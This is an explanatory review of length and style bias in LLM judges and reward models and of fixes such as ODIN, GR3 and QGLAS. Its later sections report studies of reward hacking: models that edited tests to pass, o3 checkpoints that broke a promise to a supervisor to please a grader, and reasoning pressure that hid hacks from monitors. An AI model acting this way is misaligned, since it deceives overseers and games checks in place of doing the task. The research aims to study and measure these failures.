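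Length-controlled scores also depend on which model is the judge. Dubois and colleagues found that three judges ranked the models in the same order but gave them quite different scores. Mistral Large's length-controlled win rate was 46% when it judged itself, 33% when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, and 28% when Claude 3 Opus was. Self-preference can explain only part of the gap, because Mistral Large also gave the other models higher scores than the other judges did.

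### Optimising for the corrected score

Developers who know the formula for a corrected score can optimise for that score instead of the raw one. Dubois and colleagues tried a simple attack on their own method. They took a set of GPT-4 answers and cut each one to a few characters, unless it was much better than the baseline's answer and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. Because short answers nearly always lost and answers of normal length nearly always won, a plain regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length.

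They defended against this by penalising large values of the length coefficient when fitting the regression, so that it attributes poor results to the model first and only then to length. This hardly affected models that weren't gaming the metric and cut the attacker's score to 12.2%, which is still more than three times its uncorrected score.

They also tested two simpler corrections. The first averages a model's win rate on prompts where its answer was longer with its win rate on prompts where its answer was shorter. The same attack gained 41 points against this method, because a few good long answers can make up one whole group and count for half of the total. The second divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. The attack gained only 3.6 points against it, compared with 8.5 against the regression, but the score changed more when a model was prompted to be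 verbose and agreed slightly less well with Arena.

Other attacks ignore length altogether: a single fixed answer, returned for every instruction, has reached high length-controlled win rates.

HealthBench's length adjustment deducts 2.99 points per 500 characters, so adding a passage of that length improves the adjusted score only if it raises the raw score by more than 2.99 points. That is a reasonable incentive if the rubric measures what patients need. Otherwise, it rewards packing as many creditable items as possible into a short answer. The medical rubric experiment that halved the response limit gives some cause for concern, because shorter answers made almost the same mistakes about what mattered most. OpenAI leaves the details of the penalty out of the prompts, so a model can't read them during the test, but a developer could still use the adjusted score to choose between versions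 in training.

Arena lets companies test several unreleased variants of a model under anonymous names and shares conversations from these tests to help them improve the model, according to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that undisclosed private testing and unequal access to data have let some companies overfit their models to Arena.

Luck alone can produce a gain when a company tests many variants. If ten variants are equally strong and each score has a random error of 10 points, the highest scorer will appear about 15 points too strong on average. Arena limits this effect by marking the score of a model it tested anonymously as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public release. New votes remove the luck, but they don't correct for a variant that won because voters like a habit the regression doesn't measure.

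Companies do tune models for these votes, as Meta did with the experimental Llama 4 Maverick. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, said it would add the publicly available version to the leaderboard, and tightened its rules. The model fell in rank under the version of style control that includes tone, which suggests that voters preferred it partly for how it wrote. Arena's developers published that version in the same month, after the model had benefited from the votes.

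## How can length be taken out of the reward, and at what cost?

Developers can correct a reward model so that its scores depend less on length, or they can leave the scores alone and penalize length during reinforcement learning. In the best recent experiments, answers became about a third shorter with almost no loss of judged quality. The usual drawback of a correction is that it also removes credit for useful detail, and a badly designed penalty can teach a policy to stop reasoning altogether.

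### Two scores, one of which is discarded

An ordinary reward model has one output layer, or *head*, that turns its internal activations into a score. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave it two heads, one for quality and one for length, and fitted the sum of their scores to human comparisons in the usual way. An extra term in the loss pulls the two scores apart. If $r_Q$ is the quality score, $r_L$ the length score, $L$ the number of tokens and $\rho$ a correlation, the term is

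$$|\rho(r_Q,L)|-\rho(r_L,L).$$

The reward model has a quality head and a length head. One term in the training loss pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards 0 and the length score's towards 1. Another term keeps the two heads from using the same direction in the activations. During reinforcement learning, the developers discard the length head and train the policy on the quality score alone.

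On a test set of human comparisons, this cut the rank correlation between score and length from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But some bias remained. The corrected model agreed with people 82% of the time when they preferred the longer answer, and only 45% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs, so these figures imply that the corrected model chose it in about 73%, compared with 78% before the correction.

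The near-zero correlation probably hides this because it pools answers to many different prompts. A reward model can show no correlation across prompts and still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison GRPO uses.

### Letting the question decide

A reward model that ignores length altogether also loses some of what people were judging by, as Bu and colleagues found. Their remedy keeps the length head and adds a third head, which reads only the prompt and decides how much the length score should count:

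$$r(x,y)=r_Q(x,y)+w(x)\,r_L(x,y).$$

They compared this with ODIN and with a reward model trained on length-balanced data. GPT-4o then compared each policy's answers with those of a policy trained on the uncorrected reward model.

| Reward model | Agreement with human choices | Average answer length | Wins / losses against the uncorrected policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 261 | – |
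| Balanced data | 59.1% | 125 | 25% / 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 206 | 28% / 31% |
| Question-dependent | 63.2% | 228 | 37% / 28% |

The question-dependent model was the only one of the three corrections that did not lower accuracy. It disagreed with people on 47% of the comparisons where they had chosen the shorter answer, down from 64% without a correction. But it disagreed more often where they had chosen the longer one, on 30% of comparisons instead of 19%.

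The win rates are weaker evidence, because among the corrected policies they rise with answer length, and GPT-4o may favour longer answers. Under this method, the policy can also still earn more reward by writing more wherever $w(x)$ is positive.

### Fitting the length bonus and subtracting it

Removing the effect of length doesn't always require retraining the reward model. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bonus that depends only on length. They fit a smooth curve of score against length to a large set of already scored answers, then subtract the curve from the scores. They fit the curve with locally weighted regression, which fits a short line around each length and gives the most weight to answers closest to that length.

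Suppose answers of about 200 words score 1.0 on average and answers of about 400 words score 1.6. A 400-word answer that scores 1.7 beats a 200-word answer that scores 1.3. Subtracting the average score for each length leaves the longer answer with 0.1 and the shorter one with 0.3, so the shorter answer now ranks higher.

Across 33 reward models, the calibration raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3.11 points on average, though the worst-affected model lost about one point. Huang and colleagues also tested it in training, using the FsfairX reward model to choose preferred and rejected answers for DPO on Llama-3-8B. Calibrating the scores first raised the policy's length-controlled win rate from 41.8% to 51.4% and shortened its answers from 2,404 characters to 1,867. The model's average on eight other benchmarks was 62.7 before DPO and fell to 60.5 with the original scores and 61.9 with the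 calibrated ones.

The method assumes that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. If longer answers are better, it removes credit for real quality, as length-controlled win rates do. Huang and colleagues offer a setting that subtracts only part of the curve, but the developer must then decide how much of the length effect reflects quality. The curve also pools answers across all prompts, so the correction may not hold among answers to a single prompt, as in best-of-N selection.

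### Pairs that differ in only one respect

Changing the training data can show a reward model directly how much length should count. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, started from 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred answer was longer. GPT-4o mini wrote variants of these answers. Some kept the meaning but changed the length, for example by adding or cutting filler, while others kept the length but changed the content, for example by removing a detail or replacing a fact.

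When a reference reward model scores a long answer above a short one, the researchers rewrite each answer at the other's length without changing its meaning and score the pair again. If the verdict reverses in most of these tests, they conclude that length decided the original comparison. By this test, length decided 47% of the comparisons. They then train a new reward model to score the original short answer above the shortened version of the long one, and to score an answer above a version of the same length with worse content.

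A 3-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO against the new reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2%, compared with 19.0% under the old one, and its answers were 45% shorter. But the new reward model had hardly learned to recognise better answers. It scored 50.6% on RewardBench, where guessing would score about 50% and the old reward model scored 48.6%. On pairs where people preferred a much shorter answer, accuracy rose from 25% to 49%, because the new model no longer favoured longer answers.

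That makes the policy's improvement hard to explain. Brevity alone can't account for it, because the researchers' own version of ODIN produced answers of similar length and won only 12% of the time. The labels are also questionable. If shortening an answer removed something useful, the reversed verdict may be correct, in which case the original preference was not a mistake about length.

### Removing a direction from the activations

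Fein and colleagues work inside a reward model that is already trained. They feed it wordy and concise versions of correct solutions and record its final activations, the list of numbers from which the output layer computes the score. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a "verbosity direction" $p$. For any new answer with activations $h$, they remove the part that lies along this direction:

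$$h'=h-(p\cdot h)\,p.$$

If the output layer computes the score as a weighted sum $v\cdot h$, the new score is

$$v\cdot h'=v\cdot h-(v\cdot p)(p\cdot h).$$

The sign of $v\cdot p$ shows whether the reward model rewarded or penalised wordiness, and the subtraction cancels the bias in either direction. The newer reward models in their mathematics test penalise wordiness, while DeBERTa rewards it, so a penalty on long answers would have made the newer models' error worse. The projection narrowed the gap between wordy and concise solutions in both cases, without lowering accuracy on the concise ones.

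The projection needs few labelled examples and no assumption about how reward changes with length. But it removes the effect on the reward of everything that separates the two sets of solutions, including any mistakes in the padded versions. It also applies the same correction to every prompt, whether or not the reader wants detail.

### A fixed price per token

During reinforcement learning, the simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount $\alpha$ for each token or character:

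$$r'=r-\alpha L.$$

Singhal and colleagues tried an early length penalty that scaled with the spread of the rewards. In the tests for *ODIN*, a fixed penalty on length gave better answers at a given length than no correction, and the two-headed reward model did better still.

A length penalty that suits one reward model may be useless for another, because their scores are on different scales. Huang and colleagues tried subtracting 0.001 points per character, so 1,000 extra characters lowered the score by one point. That is a large penalty if the scores of competing answers usually differ by half a point and a trivial one if they differ by hundreds of points. In the DPO experiment with FsfairX, the penalty gave a length-controlled win rate of 50.0%, nearly as good as calibration. For another reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, it made no difference to how far prompting for wordier or briefer answers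 could move the score. That measure stayed at 37.8%, while calibration cut it to 11.8%.

Subtracting a length penalty also lets a policy raise its reward just by writing less. Suppose a useful 400-token answer to a hard question scores 0.3, and the penalty is 0.001 per token. The answer's reward is −0.1, while an empty answer that scores 0 has a reward of 0, so the policy gets more reward by writing nothing. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* that every subtractive penalty in their comparison rapidly shortened responses and lowered task reward.

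### How a brevity bonus removed the reasoning

A policy trained at Gnani.AI, an Indian company, took this shortcut as far as it could go. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes an unreleased version of the company's model for English and eight Indian languages, trained against an LLM judge. The judge compared final answers without seeing the reasoning before them, so its verdicts did not directly control the length of that reasoning. The team tried three ways to control that length.

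| Design | Result |
|---|---|
| Bonus for the shortest reasoning | Average reasoning fell from 6,020 characters to zero |
| Target length, with a penalty on either side | Reasoning became 60% shorter, and the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell by more than 25 points |
| No penalty below a generous limit, a penalty above it | The judge's scores held up, and the team adopted this design |

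With the bonus for the shortest reasoning, the judge's scores rose even as the reasoning disappeared. A developer watching only those scores would have thought training was going well. Limiting the bonus to highly rated answers might not have helped, since the same judge would have supplied the ratings.

Raj and colleagues conclude that if a reward gives a bonus for the extreme value of something a policy can easily change, the policy will go to that extreme to collect it. A length limit avoids this if reasoning already within the limit earns nothing extra for being shorter. Raj and colleagues don't report how the adopted design affected the AIME score, so any loss in mathematical performance is unclear.

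### Scaling the reward instead of subtracting from it

Li and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor that shrinks with length. In their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), an answer with reward $R$ and length $\ell$ earns

$$\hat R=\frac{R}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average length of the answers sampled for that prompt. A useless answer with a reward of 0 still earns 0 however short it is, so brevity alone pays nothing.

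The length penalty is also larger for better answers. With $\alpha=0.33$, the value they chose, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. Doubling the length from the average therefore lowers the reward by 0.12 points if it was 0.8 before the penalty, but by only 0.015 if it was 0.1. The formula compares each answer's length with that of other answers to the same prompt, so an answer isn't penalized more just because its question needs a long one.

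The reward must not be negative. Longer answers are multiplied by a smaller factor, which would bring a score of −2 closer to zero and so reward a bad answer for being longer. Li and colleagues avoid this by converting the reward model's scores to a scale from 0 to 1. To set $\alpha$, they consider a hypothetical answer of average length with the highest reward in its group. They choose the largest $\alpha$ that keeps this answer's advantage from becoming negative in at least 99.9% of groups.

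They tested the method on Qwen3 models without a reasoning stage, using a Skywork reward model and scoring the results on Arena-Hard.

| Training | Qwen3-4B score | Tokens | Qwen3-8B score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 77.2 | 1,171 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 90.6 | 2,343 |
| GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 92.8 | 1,178 |

Ordinary training doubled the length of the answers, while GR3 reached the same or better scores with little or no growth. The policy therefore didn't need the extra length to score well with the LLM judge, but the scores can't show whether the shorter answers omitted something that the judge overlooked.

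### When a length bonus reverses the lesson

NVIDIA's 2025 report on its Nemotron 3 Nano model introduced another method, *group-relative length control*. As Weng and colleagues describe it, the method treats the reasoning and the final answer separately. Within each group, the shortest text gets a weight of 1, the longest gets 0, and the others fall in between in proportion to their length. The method subtracts the group's average from each weight, multiplies the result by 0.5 and adds it to the reward. The shortest reasoning and the shortest final answer each get another 0.5 only if the response's quality score is at or above the group's 80th percentile.

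Three answers of 100, 200 and 500 tokens would get weights of 1, 0.75 and 0, and reward changes of +0.21, +0.08 and −0.29 before any further bonus. Answers of 100, 101 and 104 tokens would get the same changes, because the method uses only the order and relative spacing of the lengths, even when the differences are too small to matter to a reader.

Both GR3 and NVIDIA's method change the rewards before the algorithm calculates advantages. Weng and colleagues point out that this can affect answers that received no adjustment themselves. If $\delta_i$ is the change to answer $i$'s reward, its distance from the group average becomes

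$$(r_i-\bar r)+(\delta_i-\bar\delta).$$

An answer that scores 0.79 in a group averaging 0.78 is 0.01 above the average, so training reinforces it. If the answer gets no brevity bonus but the group's average bonus exceeds 0.01, it falls below the new average and training discourages it. In the table, one short answer gets a bonus of 0.08, which makes the average bonus 0.02.

| Answer | Tokens | Judge's score | Distance from average | Bonus | Distance after the bonus |
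|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 300 | 0.79 | +0.01 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Q | 500 | 0.81 | +0.03 | 0 | +0.01 |
| R | 150 | 0.77 | −0.01 | 0.08 | +0.05 |
| S | 600 | 0.75 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.05 |

P goes from reinforced to discouraged, although its score and length are the same. R, which the judge rated below average, becomes the most strongly reinforced answer in the group.

Weng and colleagues measured how often such *sign reversals* happen by applying GR3 to answers stored from earlier training runs. With graded scores, the method reversed the sign of 11.73% of advantages on average. The rate was 5% with a reward model, 12% with an LLM judge's overall score and 19% with rubric scores. When they converted the same scores to 0 or 1 in four different ways, the average fell to 0.30%.

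The reversals do some harm. When every reversed advantage was set to zero, the policy trained with GR3 kept 87% of the quality gain from ordinary training, compared with 76% for unmodified GR3, at almost the same length. When the original advantages were restored instead, it kept 80%.

### Why checkable answers make penalties easier

When a program marks each answer right or wrong, a developer can give a bonus for brevity only to correct answers. Correct answers otherwise earn the same reward, so favouring the shortest doesn't override any difference in quality that the reward measures. The gap in reward between right and wrong answers is also large. If half the answers in a group are correct, each correct one scores 0.5 above the average, and a small bonus can't reverse that.

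The share of correct answers also gives a rough measure of difficulty. One method that Weng and colleagues cite compares lengths only among correct answers, and favors brevity more strongly when more of the answers in a group are correct. If it favors brevity too strongly, accuracy falls and the developer can see the drop.

A judge's graded scores have no such dividing line. The difference between 0.79 and 0.81 may be a real difference in quality or a grading error, and a developer has to decide how much extra length it justifies. The same 0.02 difference may also mean different things for different prompts.

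Binary rewards don't remove the problem completely. If 15 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one scores only about 0.06 above the average, and a length penalty can push the longest of them below the average. The 0.30% figure may be too low for easy mathematics questions, because three of the four conversions it is based on counted a fixed 25%, 50% or 75% of answers as successes.

Length penalties can also hurt performance in mathematics. In tests by Li and colleagues with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one method that penalised length only in correct answers lowered the score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 87.2 under ordinary training to 60.5. Its score on the harder AIME questions hardly changed. Another method, which cut answers off at about 4,000 tokens, lowered the AIME score from 41.0 to 32.5, while the MATH500 score barely changed, at 86.5.

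### Letting quality decide the sign

Weng and colleagues designed Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping (QGLAS) to make sign reversals impossible. It first calculates every advantage from the judge's scores alone. It then adds a bonus to an answer only if its advantage is already positive and it is shorter than the average of the positive-advantage answers:

$$\tilde A_i=A_i+\lambda h_i.$$

Here $h_i$ is 0 for an answer of that average length and rises to 1 for an answer half as long or shorter. Every other answer has $h_i=0$ and keeps its original advantage. Since the method only adds to positive advantages, it cannot change any advantage's sign.

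The strength $\lambda$ varies between groups. It grows with the overall spread of the scores and shrinks as the scores of the favoured answers move apart, so brevity counts for more when the judge rates the best answers about equally.

In the example above, P and Q have positive advantages, and their average length is 400 tokens. P is 25% shorter than this average, so $h=0.5$. If the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, as in Weng and colleagues' runs, the published settings give $\lambda\approx0.021$. P's advantage rises from 0.01 to about 0.02, while Q's stays at 0.03. R is the shortest, but its advantage doesn't rise because the judge rated it below average.

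Weng and colleagues compared the three methods at settings that made answers about 30% shorter than quality-only training did. Each score is an average across instruction following, difficult prompts and creative writing. "Gain kept" is the share of the improvement from quality-only training that remains.

| Training | Qwen3-4B tokens | Average score | Gain kept | GLM-4.7-Flash tokens | Average score | Gain kept |
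|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3,792 | 20.5 | – | 6,571 | 43.0 | – |
| Quality only | 4,207 | 32.0 | 100% | 7,199 | 60.3 | 100% |
| GR3 | 2,824 | 29.2 | 76% | 4,780 | 55.1 | 70% |
| NVIDIA's method | 2,877 | 29.1 | 75% | 4,935 | 54.8 | 68% |
| QGLAS | 2,845 | 32.3 | 102% | 4,904 | 60.0 | 98% |

QGLAS outperformed both alternatives in each of three repeated runs on Qwen. It also kept 99% of the gain when the reward came from a rubric or an LLM judge's overall score. Preserving the signs was only part of the reason, since a version with the same $\lambda$ for every group also never reversed a sign but kept only 82% of the gain.

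QGLAS kept 102% of Qwen's average gain, but not every task improved. About nine tenths of the net gain came from creative writing, which GPT-4.1 judged. On IFBench, which a program checks, quality-only training had already lowered Qwen's score, and QGLAS lowered it further, from 26.9 to 26.0.

Scores also fall as the pressure for brevity increases. With mild settings that shortened answers by 14% to 26%, Qwen's average score was higher than with quality-only training. It kept 81% of the gain when answers were 39% shorter, but only 74% when they were 46% shorter. GR3 kept 45% of the gain with answers 49% shorter.

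Li and colleagues saw no such loss with GR3 in their chat tests. Their models wrote no separate reasoning, whereas Weng and colleagues counted and shortened the reasoning along with the answer. The two groups also used different training algorithms and tests, so the size of GR3's disadvantage may not carry over to other settings.

### When the judge has the sign wrong

QGLAS preserves the judge's verdict even when the judge is wrong. The earlier example of four answers, with a judge that adds one point per hundred words, shows this problem. The last two columns show what GR3 (with $\alpha=0.33$) and QGLAS would do, again without dividing by the standard deviation.

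| Answer | True quality | Words | Judge's score | Advantage without length control | With GR3 | With QGLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 100 | 8 | −0.5 | +0.63 | −0.5 |
| B | 6 | 200 | 8 | −0.5 | −0.10 | −0.5 |
| C | 6 | 300 | 9 | +0.5 | +0.01 | +0.67 |
| D | 5 | 400 | 9 | +0.5 | −0.54 | +0.5 |

GR3 reverses signs, so it reinforces A, the best answer, and discourages D, the worst. QGLAS still discourages A and reinforces D. It shifts some weight towards C, the shorter of the two answers the judge overrated, but it can't help an answer the judge marked down for being short.

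A sign reversal is therefore harmful when the judge ranked the answers correctly and useful when it misranked them because of length. Weng and colleagues' experiments mostly concern the first case, since Qwen's answers grew only slightly under their three judges. If a judge strongly favours length, a developer would need to correct its scores before using QGLAS. GR3 would penalise wordy answers twice if the judge already marks them down.

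## Does learning to win on style spread to other ways of pleasing the grader?

Reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it believes its grader rewards, and so can training that teaches it to cheat on tests. It is unclear whether learning to win on style has the same effect, because the experiments that measured this responsiveness trained models on coding tasks or on outright cheating. A model can also become verbose without any notion of a grader.

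### Habit or grader-seeking?

A policy that writes long, heavily formatted answers may simply have habits that training reinforced. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. Running right usually led to the coin, so the agent could earn the reward without learning what it was for.

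Training may also strengthen *reward-seeking*, the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a model judge or a program, such as a set of tests for code.

While the grader's preferences stay the same, the two kinds of policy can write identical answers, which makes them indistinguishable in training. They should behave differently once they learn that the preferences have changed. The made-up figures below show how often three policies would write a list under two opposite beliefs about the grader's preferences.

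| Policy | Grader prefers lists, users prefer prose | Grader prefers prose, users prefer lists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a habit of writing lists | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Seeks the grader's approval | 90% | 20% | +70 points |
| Tries to serve users | 20% | 90% | −70 points |

The model has to believe that users and the grader want different things. If it learned only that the grader prefers lists, it might infer that users like them too, and write more lists to help users. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

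### Giving copies of a model opposite beliefs

Højmark's team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed a model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. One copy of the model trained on documents in which the grader prefers one style and another authority prefers the opposite. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences swapped. Each copy saw about 9,000 documents, which describe what each authority prefers but never show an AI acting on it, since the model could then imitate what it read.

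Stating the preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a model may disbelieve it or suspect a test. In one transcript, a model chose the users' preferred style because it expected graders to reward that choice.

The preferences concern three matters of Python style: whether to build lists with a compact expression or a loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and how to handle errors. The researchers chose them because none has a correct answer. If $R_1$ is how often a model uses a style when the grader prefers it, and $R_2$ how often when the grader prefers the alternative, the gap is

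$$\Delta=\log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The logarithms keep the measure sensitive when a model already uses a style almost always or almost never.

To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already leaned that way, and the training may not have fully overcome that tendency. A change in the gap during training is therefore easier to interpret than its size at any one time.

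### Later checkpoints of o3 sided more with the grader

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a training run meant to improve capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the opposing authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents.

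The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. These results came from a single run, and most of the tasks were short.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swaps these preferences.

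| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had learned from any documents, so documents about a grader that rewards completion hardly changed its behaviour. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty nearly stopped the promise-breaking. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

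These results show that sensitivity to a grader can affect honesty as well as style, but not that a preference for long answers or bold type would produce that sensitivity. Højmark and colleagues chose coding partly because it gives a model clear clues about what earns reward, such as whether tests pass. They suggest that the same model might rely on simple rules for satisfying users in ordinary chat and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training.

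### From one way of cheating to others

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had been rewarded during reinforcement learning for writing code that passed a set of tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how much each model's use of compact lists followed the grader's preference, averaged over the three opposing authorities.

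| Model | Original | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing tests wouldn't explain the change. Learning to cheat seems to have made both models more willing to follow a grader's preferences in general, including on style. The effect was much smaller in Kimi K2.5, perhaps because it had learned the cheating less thoroughly. Redwood had separately noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly.

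*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), argues that stylistic habits can lead to a wider pursuit of reward. On their account, a policy first exploits surface features such as length. From this it learns a general strategy of improving what the evaluator can see, because that brings more reward than doing the task. A more capable policy may then start to model the evaluator itself.

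The survey supports this with experiments on more explicit gaming. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models on demonstrations of low-stakes reward hacking. The models went on to hack rewards in new settings, and some also misbehaved in broader ways that the demonstrations didn't include. In another experiment, Denison and colleagues trained assistants in a series of increasingly exploitable environments. Success at the easier forms of gaming made later ones more likely, and in some cases the assistants tampered with the reward itself without having been trained to do so.

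Harmless gaming can therefore spread, at least in some models. But demonstrations of reward hacking give a model examples of satisfying a grader instead of doing the task, and a reward model that gives long answers an extra half point does not. The policy may never produce anything that it would represent as cheating, and a longer answer may also be more helpful. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe a plausible way for verbosity to lead to modelling the evaluator, but the experiments they cite begin at a later stage than verbosity.

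### Penalising the visible sign

Reading a model's written reasoning can miss some of its reward-seeking behaviour, even when nobody has trained the model to leave that behaviour out of its reasoning. On tests designed to reveal whether a model is pursuing reward, two of the o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

Training on the reasoning can make the problem worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a later analysis of a small run in which training put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose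 from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Hacking-related words fell much more than openly discussed hacks did. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80.

In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. That supports the explanation that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The drop doesn't show that the model meant to conceal anything, because training makes any sentence that lowers the reward less likely, whether or not the model represents a grader.

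Penalties for stylistic habits carry a similar risk. A penalty for self-praise, for example, may remove the phrases that a monitor can recognise while the judge still rewards subtler claims of success. A developer who sees fewer of these phrases can't conclude that the policy has stopped exploiting the judge.

### Why verbosity may say nothing about motives

A faulty reward is enough to explain much of how style changes during training. Best-of-N selection can favour longer answers without changing the policy, and DPO lengthened answers without a separate grader for the policy to learn about. The earlier formula for growth in length doesn't include the policy's beliefs.

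Some learned habits also look nothing like an attempt to work out what a judge wants. Baldo and colleagues' policy put the word "galactic" into almost every story, which a policy reasoning about a fiction judge's preferences probably would not have done.

The results with planted biases also fit the view that the policy learned only from the answers it happened to sample. Qwen3-4B could easily produce a warm tone or self-praise when asked, yet it never adopted the warm tone in one task and was slow to adopt self-praise in both. But the policy wasn't told about the bonus for these traits, so even a policy optimizing for the grader's approval could have missed it. Habits are enough to explain the results, but the experiments can't rule out grader-seeking because they didn't test for it.

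Training against a judge with one fixed preference gives a policy little incentive to learn anything more general. If bold type earns a bonus on every prompt, the policy can get the full bonus by always using bold type. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow because tracking what the grader rewards works across many environments. By that reasoning, a mixture of judges with conflicting preferences should encourage reward-seeking more than a single reward model that favors long answers. Rubrics that differ from prompt to prompt might also encourage it, since the policy could gain by guessing what each one contains.

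The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If verbosity is only a habit, correcting the reward and continuing to train should remove it. But if training has also strengthened grader-seeking, the policy may drop the old style just as readily and still tend to follow the grader on matters such as honesty. A new stylistic habit after the correction wouldn't show which explanation is right, because either kind of policy could start exploiting another feature that the judge still rewards.

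### An experiment that could settle it

Højmark and colleagues did not train a policy on a judge's style preferences alone and then test it for wider grader-seeking, and neither did the experiments on gaming that the survey uses to support its argument. Existing methods would make this possible. Researchers could train three copies of one model with the same prompts and algorithm but different rewards:

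- a score for quality alone
- the same score plus a fixed bonus for length and bold type
- the same score plus a bonus for a style that varies between graders, with a clue in each prompt about which grader will score the answer

They would then give each copy opposite beliefs about a preference that played no part in its training, such as British or American spelling, and measure how much it sided with the grader over users. The promise test would show whether any change also affected its honesty.

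If style training creates only habits, the second copy should write longer answers with more bold type but follow the grader's spelling no more than the first copy does. If it strengthens grader-seeking, the second copy should follow that spelling more. A change only in the third copy would suggest that having to work out what different graders reward matters more than style itself.

With 1,000 answers per condition, the margin of sampling error on the difference between two copies' gaps would be about six percentage points, small enough to detect an effect the size of Kimi K2.5's 13-point rise. The researchers would still need to repeat the training to see how much results vary between runs.

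Finding no difference would be harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably, so a null result could mean the model did not adopt the new beliefs. Running the same spelling test on a model already known to seek reward, such as Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b, would help rule that out.
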